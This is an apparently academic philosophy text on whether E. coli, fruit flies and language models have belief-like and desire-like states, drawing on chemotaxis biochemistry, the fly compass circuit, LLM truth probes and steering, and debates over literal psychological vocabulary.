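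Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem. Citing Murray Shanahan and colleagues, they note that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to explain its behaviour with a single set of goals. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested models' preferences and found significant shifts in 37 per cent of comparisons between deployment contexts, compared with 10 per cent when only the wording changed. These shifts are a reason to doubt that a model has one set of desires, even if its factual beliefs are fairly stable.

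Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent, so one could want to win at chess while another wanted to write a poem. This partly fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that beliefs diverge as models reason, though the agents would still share many beliefs. Or a model might always want to please the user, and its inconsistent answers might be insincere. The second reply could be used to explain away almost any inconsistency, so to test it, researchers would have to say in advance what a model that wanted to please would do.

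### Text predictors and agents

Whether a system has goals may depend on more than its language model. A bare model takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "It was raining, so she took her", it may assign a high probability to "umbrella", but it takes no action. Lin points out that other software can treat the model's output as commands, for example to search a database or run a program, and add the results to the model's next input. The model still only predicts the next token at each step, but the whole loop can control something outside the model.

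Goldstein and Levinstein regard agents that write software as striking new evidence. Given a faulty program, such an agent can divide the job into parts, edit several files, run tests and try another approach when a test fails. It is natural to say the agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the program to work. This description is more informative than it would be for a system that only makes predictions, because the agent can pursue the same goal through many different actions. The agent also finds out whether its expectations were right, which gives it some of the contact with the world that Davidson required, though often only with the contents of a computer.

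Goldstein and Levinstein have three reservations about such agents. The first is that users set the agents' goals, but this is a weak objection because employees also pursue goals that other people set. The second is that the agents typically start each session without memories of the last one. This limits how long their beliefs last but doesn't prevent them from having beliefs during a task, and Lin notes that developers can add external memory. The third is that training may give the agents a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of desires. This is more serious, since an agent whose apparent goal changes with minor details of its instructions may not have that goal at all.

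Investigators of real incidents in 2026 explained agents' actions by the agents' motives. Their reports can show that these explanations made sense of the actions, but not that they would have predicted them or that the agents literally wanted anything. A fitting goal is easy to find once we know how an episode ended, and McGregor and colleagues proved that every behaviour fits some goal.

Predictions made in advance would be better evidence, and experimenters could make them by adapting the tests they use on rats. For example, while a software agent is repairing a program, they could tell it that the user no longer needs one of the features. An agent that wanted only to meet the user's needs should stop repairing that feature, while one that continued would resemble a rat pressing a lever out of habit. Experimenters could also secretly move a file the agent had already used. If the agent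 looked in the old place, found nothing and then searched elsewhere, a belief about where the file was could explain its behaviour.

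## Internal states of bacteria, insects and language models

A software agent that looks for a moved file in its old location behaves as though it had a false belief, but its behaviour doesn't show which internal state, if any, is that belief. Researchers can look for such a state more directly in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, fruit flies and language models, because they have measured and altered internal states in all three. For each, we can ask which state carries information about the world, whether changing that state changes behaviour as we would expect from its supposed content, and whether the state can be wrong.

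### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, so its next run starts in a new direction. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, a run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

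The cell can't steer towards food. It tumbles less often while the concentration of a nutrient is rising, so its runs towards the nutrient last longer than its runs away from it. *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* describes the resulting path as a biased random walk. The chemistry works as follows:

1. Nutrient molecules bind to receptors in the cell's membrane.
2. The bound receptors make an enzyme attached to them, CheA, less active.
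3. CheA therefore passes phosphate groups to fewer molecules of another protein, CheY.
4. CheY with a phosphate group makes the flagella turn clockwise, so when there is less of it, the cell tumbles less.

To respond to a change in nutrient concentration, the cell needs some record of earlier conditions. Without one, tumbling would depend only on the current concentration, and a cell in a rich spot would swim straight out of it. The record consists of methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptors. The enzyme CheR adds them, mainly to inactive receptors, which makes the receptors more active. The enzyme CheB removes them, mainly from active receptors, which makes the receptors less active. These adjustments lag behind the binding of nutrients, so the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a few seconds earlier. Like the molecular changes behind habituation in *Stentor*, the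 methyl groups are a chemical trace of earlier stimulation.

A simplified example with invented units shows how the record works. Suppose CheA's activity differs from its normal level by *m* − *c*, where *c* is the present concentration and *m* is the concentration the methyl groups currently compensate for. A cell that has been at a concentration of 10 for some time has *m* = 10 and tumbles at the normal rate. It then swims to a place where the concentration is 12. Since *m* is still 10, CheA's activity falls 2 units below normal and the cell runs for longer. A few seconds later, *m* has reached 12 and tumbling is back to normal, although the concentration is still 12. If the cell now returns to its starting point, CheA's activity rises 2 units above normal and the cell soon tumbles.

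*Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* uses a more realistic formula to simulate 1,000 bacteria. The formula weights the concentrations a cell has encountered over the last four run times, or about four seconds, by one full cycle of a sine wave. The more recent half counts positively and the earlier half negatively. Because the weights add up to zero, a constant concentration does not affect tumbling, however high it is.

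So the methyl groups carry information about the recent concentration, and CheA's activity carries information about whether it has changed since. Mutant bacteria show that these states control behaviour. Cells without CheR rarely tumble, while cells without CheB tumble most of the time, as the chemistry predicts. But these mutations are permanent and crude, so a better test would be to briefly add methyl groups in a normal cell. If the methyl groups are a record of past concentration, the cell should tumble as though it had just left an area of higher concentration.

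### What would count as a bacterium's mistake

A wasted movement isn't always a misrepresentation. A cell swimming towards food sometimes tumbles because a low level of active CheY makes tumbling unlikely but not impossible. To find a misrepresentation, we need a case in which CheA's activity is low but the condition that low activity represents doesn't hold.

If an experimenter releases a chemical that binds to the receptors but that the cell can't digest, the cell makes longer runs towards something useless. If she instead raises the nutrient concentration evenly throughout the dish, the cell runs for longer although its direction is no better than any other. In both cases, low activity is inaccurate if it means that food lies ahead, but accurate if it means that more receptors are occupied than a few seconds ago. The same difficulty arose with McCarthy's candle, over whether a thermostat's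 state concerns the room or the sensor.

The cell's own chemistry offers a better candidate for error. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* examines cases where the methyl groups don't compensate fully for a lasting stimulus. A cell in a steady concentration of attractant might then keep tumbling less than usual, as it would if the concentration were still rising. If the function of the cell's internal state is to indicate change, that state would be wrong even about what had changed at the receptors. The chemistry alone doesn't give the state that function, so we would need a theory of function such as Millikan's to call this an error.

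### The fruit fly's compass

Experimenters can read a state in a fruit fly's brain directly, set it to a false value, and compare it with what the fly does next. In experiments by Seelig and Jayaraman, which *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes, a fly with its head fixed walked on a Styrofoam ball floating on air. When the fly tried to turn, the ball rotated under it and a pattern of lights moved around it, so it saw roughly what it would have seen if it had turned. Meanwhile, a microscope recorded activity in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped part of the brain that the researchers divided into 16 wedges. At some headings, about five or six wedges became active together. This bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns.

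*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* explains that the bump follows the fly's turns even in darkness, so it doesn't simply copy what the fly sees. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, it also persists when the fly stops moving. Theorists call a network that behaves like this a ring attractor. Active neurons excite their neighbours and suppress the rest of the ring, so activity settles into a single bump that can stay at any point. Other cells, called PEN neurons, signal how fast the fly is turning and move the bump around the ring. Landmarks can also correct its position.

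Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, moved the bump artificially by puffing the chemical ATP onto PEN neurons that carried a receptor for it, while the fly walked steadily in one direction. The bump jumped to a new position, as it would if the fly had turned. Shortly afterwards, the fly typically made a turn that brought the bump back the short way round. It usually turned right after a clockwise jump and, on average, left after a counterclockwise one. In flies without the genetic element that put the receptor in these neurons, the bump rarely jumped after a puff.

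A general startle response doesn't explain the result, because opposite jumps led to opposite turns. The result also agrees with earlier work. However, the evidence comes from four flies, and the turn returned the bump to its original position in only 40 per cent of trials. The other trials aren't necessarily evidence against the compass explanation. The researchers inferred from steady walking that a fly was keeping to a particular heading, but some flies may not have been, or may have changed course for another reason.

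To steer, a fly needs a goal direction as well as a compass reading. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* describes FC2 neurons, which seem to set this goal and have their own bump of activity. The experimenters used light to move the bump back and forth between two positions that should correspond to opposite directions. The flies settled on headings that differed by 166° on average, close to the predicted 180°. In control flies, whose neurons didn't respond to the light, the headings for the two light positions overlapped more.

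The two experiments separate a state that works like a belief from one that works like a desire. Suppose a fly's goal is a heading of 90°, it is facing 90°, and its compass reads 90°. If an experimenter shifts the compass to 60°, the fly should turn by 30° until the compass reads 90° again, which leaves it facing 120° and missing its goal. If she shifts the goal to 270° instead, the fly should turn around and face 270°, its new goal, with its compass still correct. This meets part of Carruthers's standard for insect minds, but he also requires states with parts that stand for things, and the position of a bump has no such parts.

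The compass can also be wrong without an experimenter's interference. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* reports computer simulations in which the bump followed a visible landmark accurately but drifted in darkness while the heading stayed fixed. The typical drift ranged from about 3° to 23°, depending on the wiring the researchers assumed. Real flies may drift by different amounts, but the simulations show how small errors could build up until a landmark corrected them. Both sight and movement can set the bump's position, so the circuit comes closer than the bacterium's receptors to the constancy that Burge requires.

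### Reading and steering a language model

A language model converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers and changes these lists layer by layer. The numbers in the last layer determine which token it predicts next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking for beliefs in these numbers. They doubt we can find stable beliefs from behaviour alone, since a model mostly produces text and nobody can reward it with money for an honest bet. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which they can't do with a person.

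The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier separate from the model. Researchers train one to detect truth as follows:

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
2. They give each statement to the model and record the numbers in one layer, often for the last token.
3. They train the probe to sort these lists of numbers into those from true statements and those from false ones. The probe never receives the statements themselves.
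4. They test it on statements that they left out of its training.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose a list had two, with weights 1 and −1. A statement that produced the list (3, 1) would score 3 − 1 = 2, which the standard formula 1/(1 + e^−score) converts to a probability of 0.88 that the statement is true. The list (1, 3) would score −2, which gives 0.12. The weights define a direction, and the further a list lies along it, the higher the probability the probe gives that the statement is true.

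*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe of this type that Bürger and colleagues built in 2024. The probe used preprocessed numbers from layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B and classified unambiguous true and false statements in a test set with 94 per cent accuracy.

Researchers can also use the direction to steer the model, which means changing the numbers while the model runs. In the example, subtracting twice the weights turns (3, 1) into (1, 3), so the probe would now classify the true statement as false. The important test is whether the rest of the model also changes. If the model was about to call the statement true, it should now be more likely to call it false.

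### Why the early probes failed

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early truth probes that other researchers had proposed and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways.

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements and reported high accuracy, but their statements contained no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is close to chance. It fell even when they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences, so the probes had not learned to detect truth.

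Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels by looking for a direction that treated statements consistently. For example, if a statement gets a probability of 0.9, its negation should get 0.1. This condition is too weak on its own. A rule that gave 1 to every sentence without the word "not" and 0 to every sentence with it would satisfy it perfectly. So would a direction that tracked what most Westerners believe, at least on questions where most of them have an opinion.

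Marks and Tegmark (2023) had more success using simple, carefully chosen statements. They found that probes trained on one set of statements could work on another. They located their direction by subtracting the average list of numbers for false statements from the average list for true ones. They also altered the model's numbers along this direction and checked how likely it was to answer "True" or "False" about a statement. But the direction sometimes differed even between closely related statements, such as positive and negative claims about cities. One explanation they considered was that models represent the truth of various types of statement without having a single feature for truth.

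### Four standards for a belief-like state

These failures led Herrmann and Levinstein to propose four standards. They think a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree, and that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to treat the state as a belief.

- **Accuracy:** on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs, most of the beliefs that we decode should be true.
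- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs should fit together and stay the same when we reword a sentence. The method should also work on combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding should work across different subjects, such as cities, numbers and medicine.
- **Use:** the model should tend to use the state as it would use a belief in working out what to produce.

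Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because attributing beliefs to a model should help explain why it succeeds, and false beliefs rarely explain success. They compare this requirement to Davidson's method of interpreting speakers, which assumes that most of what a speaker believes is true. They don't expect a model to be accurate on every subject, and they accept that someone could train one on deliberately misleading text, as Slocum and colleagues later did with cake recipes. We would then have to compare the model's states with what it had learned, not with the facts.

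Whether a model meets the uniformity standard depends partly on the investigator's methods. Suppose a model kept track of truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that it would have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single state that represented truth, and its beliefs would be hard to find. The same model could meet the standard if investigators had better methods. A low score for uniformity is therefore weaker evidence against belief than a low score for use.

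Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards. They trained linear probes on the main stream of numbers that passes through a model and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models met the accuracy standard well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked consistently across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard theories, such as those that define a belief by the role it plays.

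This is a clear advance on the probes of 2023, which failed when "not" was added to a sentence. The result for uniformity is weaker than it may seem, because training a probe on many subjects can produce whatever direction suits them all. A probe trained only on cities that also worked on medicine would be better evidence that the model uses one representation for both. The moderate result for coherence matters more, because on Davidson's view a state that didn't fit with the states around it would not be a belief at all, though people's beliefs are also far from perfectly consistent.

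### Information that nothing uses

A successful probe may have found information that is present in a model but makes no difference to its output. Similarly, a thermostat's casing expands slightly in a warm room, and with a good enough instrument we could work out the temperature from that expansion, but only the sensor's state affects the furnace.

A probe can find information that a language model doesn't go on to use. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models sequences of symbols generated by hidden processes. The task resembles predicting whether a neighbour will carry an umbrella tomorrow from whether she carried one on previous days, without ever seeing the weather. As the sequences grew longer, the models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones. Dai and colleagues then looked for signs of particular prediction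 methods in each layer, and altered what they found to see whether the predictions changed. Earlier layers already contained some of the relevant information, but later processing bypassed it, even though a probe alone would have counted it as a success.

A probe may also compute part of the answer itself. The numbers for "Paris is the capital of France" must encode which words are in the sentence, and a powerful enough classifier could learn from its own training which combinations of words are true. Researchers prefer linear probes partly because they can do little calculation, so if one succeeds, the model has probably computed most of the answer.

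Steering is better evidence because it tests whether the model uses the information. The most persuasive results show effects that go beyond the words "true" and "false". *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes* (2025) steered models toward not believing a wrong answer they had just given. Instead of stopping after the answer, the models tended to add information that could be used to check it, such as the birthplace of a person they had named, and they retracted the answer more often. A person who begins to doubt her answer may do the same.

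That study also describes what looks like error in the internal state. The state often conflicted with other information the model had, so a model could stand by an answer that this information showed to be wrong. Further training made the state more accurate, which would amount to correcting a belief if the state is one. The models then retracted more of their wrong answers while still standing by correct ones.

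### Use without a definite content

Showing that a state affects behaviour doesn't settle what the state is about. In bacteria, insects and language models, we can redescribe an apparent error so that the state turns out to be correct.

| | *E. coli* | Fruit fly | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State** | Methyl groups and CheA activity | Position of the bump | Position along a "truth" direction |
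| **Effect of changing it** | More or less tumbling | A turn that compensates | Different verdicts and more retractions |
| **Apparent error** | A long run towards a useless chemical | A bump that drifts or jumps while the fly faces the same way | A false statement that the state marks as true |
| **Description without error** | More receptors are occupied than before | The turning signals add up to this position | People generally accept the statement |

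The alternative description is least convincing for the fly. If the bump represented only the sum of the turning signals, landmarks shouldn't move it when the fly hasn't turned. If it represents heading, that explains why landmarks and turning signals both move it to the right position for a given heading, and why the fly uses it to keep to a heading.

It is still unclear which heading the bump represents. A fly with its head fixed in place never turns; only the ball and the lights move. If the bump represents the fly's direction in the room, it is wrong for most of the experiment, but if it represents the fly's direction relative to the surrounding scene, it is right until the experimenters make the bump jump. The fly would try to turn in the same way on either interpretation, so the recordings and interventions can't show which is correct.

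The possible interpretations of an internal state differ more in a language model. Researchers have to train and test probes on settled facts, and nearly all settled facts are also widely accepted, easy to check online and endorsed by scientists. A direction in the model's activations that represented any of these properties could pass the same tests. Steering doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a model might well answer "False" if we changed its activations so that it treated "Paris is in France" as something hardly anyone accepted.

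We can narrow the possibilities by testing statements for which they predict different results, such as the common but mistaken claim that tomatoes are vegetables. If the direction classifies this as false, it doesn't represent popular belief, though it may still represent what botanists accept. Researchers could also ask the model to play someone who believes the earth is flat. If the direction then classified "The earth is flat" as true, it would seem to represent what the character accepts. If it still classified the statement as false while the character asserted it, that would be some evidence of a belief that belonged to the model rather than the role. Such tests combine internal measurements with behaviour, and *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* is also about the need for behaviour in interpreting a model.

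Herrmann and Levinstein discuss Harding's proposal that a representation in a language model must carry information, affect what the model does, and be capable of misrepresenting. They consider the last condition redundant for beliefs, because anything that represents truth could assign the wrong truth value to a statement. This is right if we already know that the state represents truth. But if it might represent what people accept, marking a false but popular statement as true may not be an error, so we can't use such cases to show that the state misrepresents.

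### Comparing the three systems

The fly's compass is the clearest case of a state that an animal uses and that can be wrong. When experimenters briefly changed that state, the fly turned as expected if it represented heading. Researchers know more about the bacterium's chemistry, but whether it seems to make errors depends on what content we assign to its states. Steering a language model has reliable effects, but researchers still don't know how the model combines its supposed beliefs with everything else that determines its output. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model trying to tell the truth and a model trying to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, yet would produce very different text.

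The order changes if we ask how much each system could represent. The fly's ring has a basic form of coherence, since it normally has one bump and so indicates one heading at a time. But it could not represent that the fly is *not* facing the lamp, or that it is facing either the lamp or the door. The ring has something like the analog content that O'Brien and Opie describe, but both it and the bacterium's receptors fail the part of the coherence standard that concerns combinations of sentences. Researchers can test whether a state extends from "Paris is in France" to its negation and to longer sentences only in language models. If intentionality has several dimensions, the language model ranks above the fly on this one and below it on another.

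Their histories also differ, which matters if content depends on function. Selection would have favoured flies whose bump matched their heading, because a fly that misjudges its heading goes the wrong way. A language model's initial training instead favours whatever helps to predict text. Representing what is true helps with prediction when writers are right, but representing what they accept would help more when they share a mistake. On a view like Millikan's, this is a reason to suspect that a state produced by this training represents what people accept. Later training that rewards true answers, even unpopular ones, would weaken that reason.

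## How scientists and the public use belief talk

Biologists often describe cells and insects in psychological terms, writing in peer-reviewed papers that neurons prefer certain inputs, plants and fruit flies decide, and bacteria communicate. The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that these words are literal and refer to the same capacities in neurons and flies as in people, a view she calls Literalism. If this view is right and extends to "believe", some resistance to attributing beliefs to simple systems may come from an unjustified assumption that human belief is the standard.

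Literalism is a weaker claim than it sounds because it is about meaning. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor accepts that the biologists' sentences may be false, but insists that they are literal claims, which evidence can support or refute.

### Four readings of "the neuron prefers"

Figdor's book *Pieces of Mind* (2018) defends Literalism partly by eliminating its rivals. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, sets out four ways to read a sentence such as "the neuron prefers this input":

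- it is nonsense, because it breaks the rules for using "prefers",
- it is a metaphor, as when we say that a car is thirsty,
- it is literal, but "prefers" is a technical term that refers to a different property in neurons than in people, or
- it is literal, and "prefers" refers to the same property in both.

Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, compares two sentences from the research literature. In one, four-month-old infants prefer looking at moving displays that resemble human walking. In the other, a resonator neuron prefers inputs that match the frequency of its own small oscillations. The two cases are qualitatively similar because the infants and the neuron both respond more to some stimuli than to others.

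The neuroscientist Max Bennett (not the philosopher who proposed the unity condition) and the philosopher Peter Hacker defend the first reading. They say that neuroscientists who write this way break the rules for using psychological words without supplying new rules. Figdor replies that the evidence has changed the rules. Her reply is convincing at least for the neuron, because anyone who understands the sentence knows it would be false if the neuron responded equally to every frequency.

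Searle favours the second reading. Figdor answers by comparing "pirouette" with "rotate". Pirouetting is something dancers do, so "the earth pirouetted around the sun" is a metaphor. "Rotate" implies nothing about what is rotating, and planets literally do it. She thinks "prefer" is like "rotate". WordNet, a database of English word meanings, lists two common senses of "prefer", liking one thing better and choosing between alternatives. Neither mentions people, and only two rare social and legal senses do. This is weak evidence, because a dictionary can omit a restriction that every speaker takes for granted. In *1. The Problem*, Figdor sets popular science aside. Richard Dawkins's "selfish genes" may be a metaphor, but that doesn't show that scientists are also using metaphors in technical papers.

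Figdor argues against the third reading with a test for changes of meaning. A child can have a cookie in her backpack and a computer can have one on its hard drive, but saying that the child and the computer each had a cookie sounds like a pun. It doesn't sound like a pun to say that infants and resonator neurons both prefer some stimuli to others.

### Senses the words already had

Figdor regards the technical reading as the strongest competitor to her own view and, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, distinguishes two versions of it. On one, psychological words refer only to behaviour when biologists apply them to non-humans. On the other, they refer to weaker capacities related to the human ones. She objects that both versions need a reason for drawing the line at human beings that doesn't simply assume the human case is the real one. Mantis shrimp vision, for example, differs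 from ours without being an inferior version of it.

Machery (2020) avoids part of this objection in *What do plants and bacteria want*. He argues that most of these uses extend senses the words already had, and that these senses may be purely behavioural. When gardeners say that ferns prefer shade, for example, they mean roughly that ferns do better in it. "My aunt and her ferns prefer the shade" is hardly a pun, because this broad sense also applies to the aunt. Passing the test may therefore show only that a word has a sense broad enough to cover both cases, and that sense may have nothing to do with minds.

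Figdor (2020), in *Why literalism is still the best game in town*, maintains that Literalism is the better interpretation. She adds that it is compatible with behaviourism, as long as we are behaviourists about people too. But this makes Literalism less useful for our question, because if "prefers" refers to a pattern of behaviour wherever it occurs, neurons can literally prefer some inputs without having any state that is about anything.

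One reviewer of Figdor's 2014 paper objected that a person's preference has an extraordinary number of consequences, while talk of a neuron's preference only redescribes what the neuron does. Figdor thought this objection assumed what the reviewer needed to prove. But we can count consequences without assuming that only people have preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee may order it, pay more for it, walk further to get it and complain when the shop runs out. The resonator neuron's preference shows up in little besides its response to its inputs.

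### A model that fits people and fruit flies

Figdor relies more on mathematical models, because a model's fit to new data doesn't depend on how much a creature resembles us. Her main example, in *2. The Evidence*, is Roger Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model of simple decisions. A person sees a noisy stimulus and answers by pressing one of two keys. According to the model, the person accumulates evidence until it reaches the threshold for one of the two answers. The evidence fluctuates, but on average it moves towards the correct answer at a rate called the drift.

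In the simplest version, both thresholds are at a distance *a* from the starting point, the drift is *v*, and we choose units that make the size of the noise 1. Then:

- probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−2*av*))
- average decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1.

Some invented numbers show how the model works.

| Case | Drift | Threshold | Correct answers | Average decision time |
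|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Harder task | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Easy task, more caution | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

A harder task makes answers both slower and less accurate, while a more cautious person gives up speed for accuracy.

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, describes how DasGupta and colleagues applied the model to fruit flies in 2014. They trained flies to choose the stronger of two odours and then varied the concentrations. When the odours were more alike, the flies did worse, as the model predicts. Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene took longer to choose but were similarly accurate. In humans, mutations in this family of genes are associated with speech and movement disorders.

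Figdor's argument from this result follows a familiar argument for other minds. My choices result from my decision-making processes, and one model describes both my choices and those of others. Either the model's terms mean the same thing when applied to the others, or I am a special case. The first explanation is simpler, so the others, including fruit flies, probably have decision-making processes too.

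### Whether a shared model means a shared property

Drayson objects that the same model often fits things of different kinds. Engineers use models of flowing liquids to predict traffic because density is related to flow in the same way in both, but traffic is not a liquid. The drift-diffusion equations above also describe a speck of pollen drifting in a gentle current of water between two walls while water molecules knock it about. They give the probability that the speck reaches the downstream wall first and how long it takes to reach either wall, but the speck doesn't decide anything.

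Figdor accepts that a model's good fit does not prove that something makes decisions. According to Drayson, she grants that if the drift-diffusion model fitted a body of water, scientists could have legitimate reasons to deny that the water was deciding. Drayson thinks we also have such reasons to deny that flies decide. Other models of decision-making include steps such as defining the problem, recalling options from memory and choosing a rule for comparing them, and nobody has successfully applied these models to flies. Figdor regards such models as biased towards people. Drayson replies that psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model from human decisions too.

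García Rodríguez objects that Figdor's argument begs the question. If we already know that flies make decisions, we can use the model to learn about the processes involved, but we can't use it to show that flies make decisions. He imagines the last human, living among automata that look and behave like people. This person would wrongly conclude, by Figdor's reasoning, that the automata have minds.

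Figdor answered that her case rests mainly on the scientific practice of extending models, in which researchers may reasonably assume that flies are doing something cognitive. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Reply to Figdor*, agrees that researchers can assume this, but says that someone asking whether psychological words literally apply to flies cannot. He is right that the assumption needs support, but the story of the automata shows only that the simplest explanation can be false, which is true of any inference of this kind. Drayson's objection is more damaging because it gives actual cases in which a shared model doesn't indicate a shared property.

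García Rodríguez suggests another way the words could be literal. Cucumbers are less typical fruits than apples, since they aren't sweet and don't end up in desserts, but they are still fruits. Similarly, there may be an open list of features relevant to cognition, such as flexible behaviour, conscious feeling and fitting certain mathematical models. People have most of them, and neurons have a few. Figdor finds this view compatible with Literalism. However, García Rodríguez requires only that a thing have at least one feature from the list. Fitting a model is one of them, so the speck of pollen might qualify unless he adds a further condition.

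### From "prefer" and "decide" to "believe"

Even if Figdor is right about neurons and flies, her conclusion may not extend to belief. We can say which input a neuron prefers without using a clause beginning with "that", but we normally need one to say what someone believes. Such clauses raise the problems Davidson and Stich found with dogs.

Figdor replies that taking a "that" clause doesn't make a verb psychological or restrict it to people. In "Success requires that we work long hours", for example, "requires" takes such a clause but doesn't attribute a mental state to success. She allows that the propositions people believe may be specific to human life, and may even depend on language, but denies that the attitude of believing must therefore be specific to humans. Human believing might be a special kind of believing, as pirouetting is a special kind of rotating.

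This shows that the grammar of "believe" doesn't exclude flies. But while we know that turning about an axis remains when we leave the dancer out of pirouetting, it isn't clear what remains when we leave out everything specific to people's beliefs. Millikan would say a state that guides behaviour favoured by selection, while Dennett would say a pattern that makes behaviour predictable. Figdor's argument doesn't settle which answer is right. García Rodríguez notes that Figdor denies that neural processes have the complex relations to beliefs, desires and intentions that human mental states have. So on her account, a neuron can have a preference without having the rest of a human mind.

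The argument from shared models is even less convincing for belief. The counting machine that Virgo and colleagues described follows Bayes' rule exactly, so if fitting a model of belief were enough for having beliefs, the machine would have beliefs about a coin. Figdor could say that other evidence outweighs the fit, but then whether the machine has beliefs would depend on that evidence and not on the fit.

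"Represent" is closer to "believe", and researchers have studied its use directly. In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery take their study of neuroscientists and psychologists to show that both groups are committed to the importance of representations in understanding the brain and the mind. Such a study is better evidence of what scientists think than a few quoted sentences. But Tonneau could still be right that scientists would do better without such concepts, however widely they are used.

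### What people attribute to language models

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested how easily the public's judgments about the mental capacities of language models change. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch no video or one of three videos, each less than five minutes long. The videos shared an introduction, a conclusion and an explanation of how language models learn. Each also had a section, based on a different one of Dennett's stances, that presented the models as machines, as tools or as companions with intentions.

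Participants then rated how far language models have 40 capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Capacities | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings even when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities it had mentioned. They found the same overall effect in August 2025 with 604 new participants and a shorter list of ten capacities. People who saw any of the videos were also more confident in their ratings than people who saw none, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether the ratings were right. People who attributed more of a mind to the models didn't necessarily trust them more. In the first study, those who saw the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who saw the companion video.

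Chen and colleagues' three categories are informal names for groups of capacities that people rated similarly. "Knowing things" and "remembering things" were in the cognitive group, which averaged 4.60 across all participants. The emotional group, which averaged 1.75, included "holding beliefs", "having intentions" and "having free will". This is surprising, because most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it. Perhaps participants used "know" loosely, as people do when they say a phone knows where it is, and "hold beliefs" for something more personal, like having convictions. If so, the results support Machery's suggestion that psychological words have several senses. They also mean that survey results may depend on whether the question is about what a model knows, thinks or believes.

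*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews other reasons why people attribute minds to things. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people watched simple shapes move and described pursuit, conflict and fear. Spatola and colleagues showed people examples of humans interacting with robots. A tendency to see life or spirit in things went with attributing more thought, but not more emotion, to robots among East Asian participants, and more emotion, but not more thought, among Western participants. Freire and colleagues add that even the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" can suggest an intentional speaker.

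None of this shows that language models lack beliefs. People's habits of attributing beliefs evolved partly because they often work, and they may sometimes work for machines too. But Chen and colleagues' groups all judged the same kind of system, and a short video changed their answers, so their ratings differed because of how the models were described, not because of any difference in the models.

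### Quasi-belief and belief*

Researchers who want to discuss what a language model will do without first settling whether it has a mind have begun to use qualified terms such as "quasi-belief". Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that these models are "at least quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing that it is raining. The term leaves open whether the system also has a real belief. Chalmers thinks the quasi-agent we talk to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's responses diverge between conversations fits this view fairly well.

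Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the people it talked to. He feels that ELIZA differs from a language model in more than degree, and he thinks we must eventually decide whether a model's beliefs are real. The ELIZA example is a good reason to require more than a loose fit between behaviour and interpretation, because without a stricter standard even McCarthy's thermostat has quasi-beliefs. But the need to decide eventually whether a model's beliefs are real doesn't show that the term "quasi-belief" is a mistake, because Chalmers introduced it to postpone that decision.

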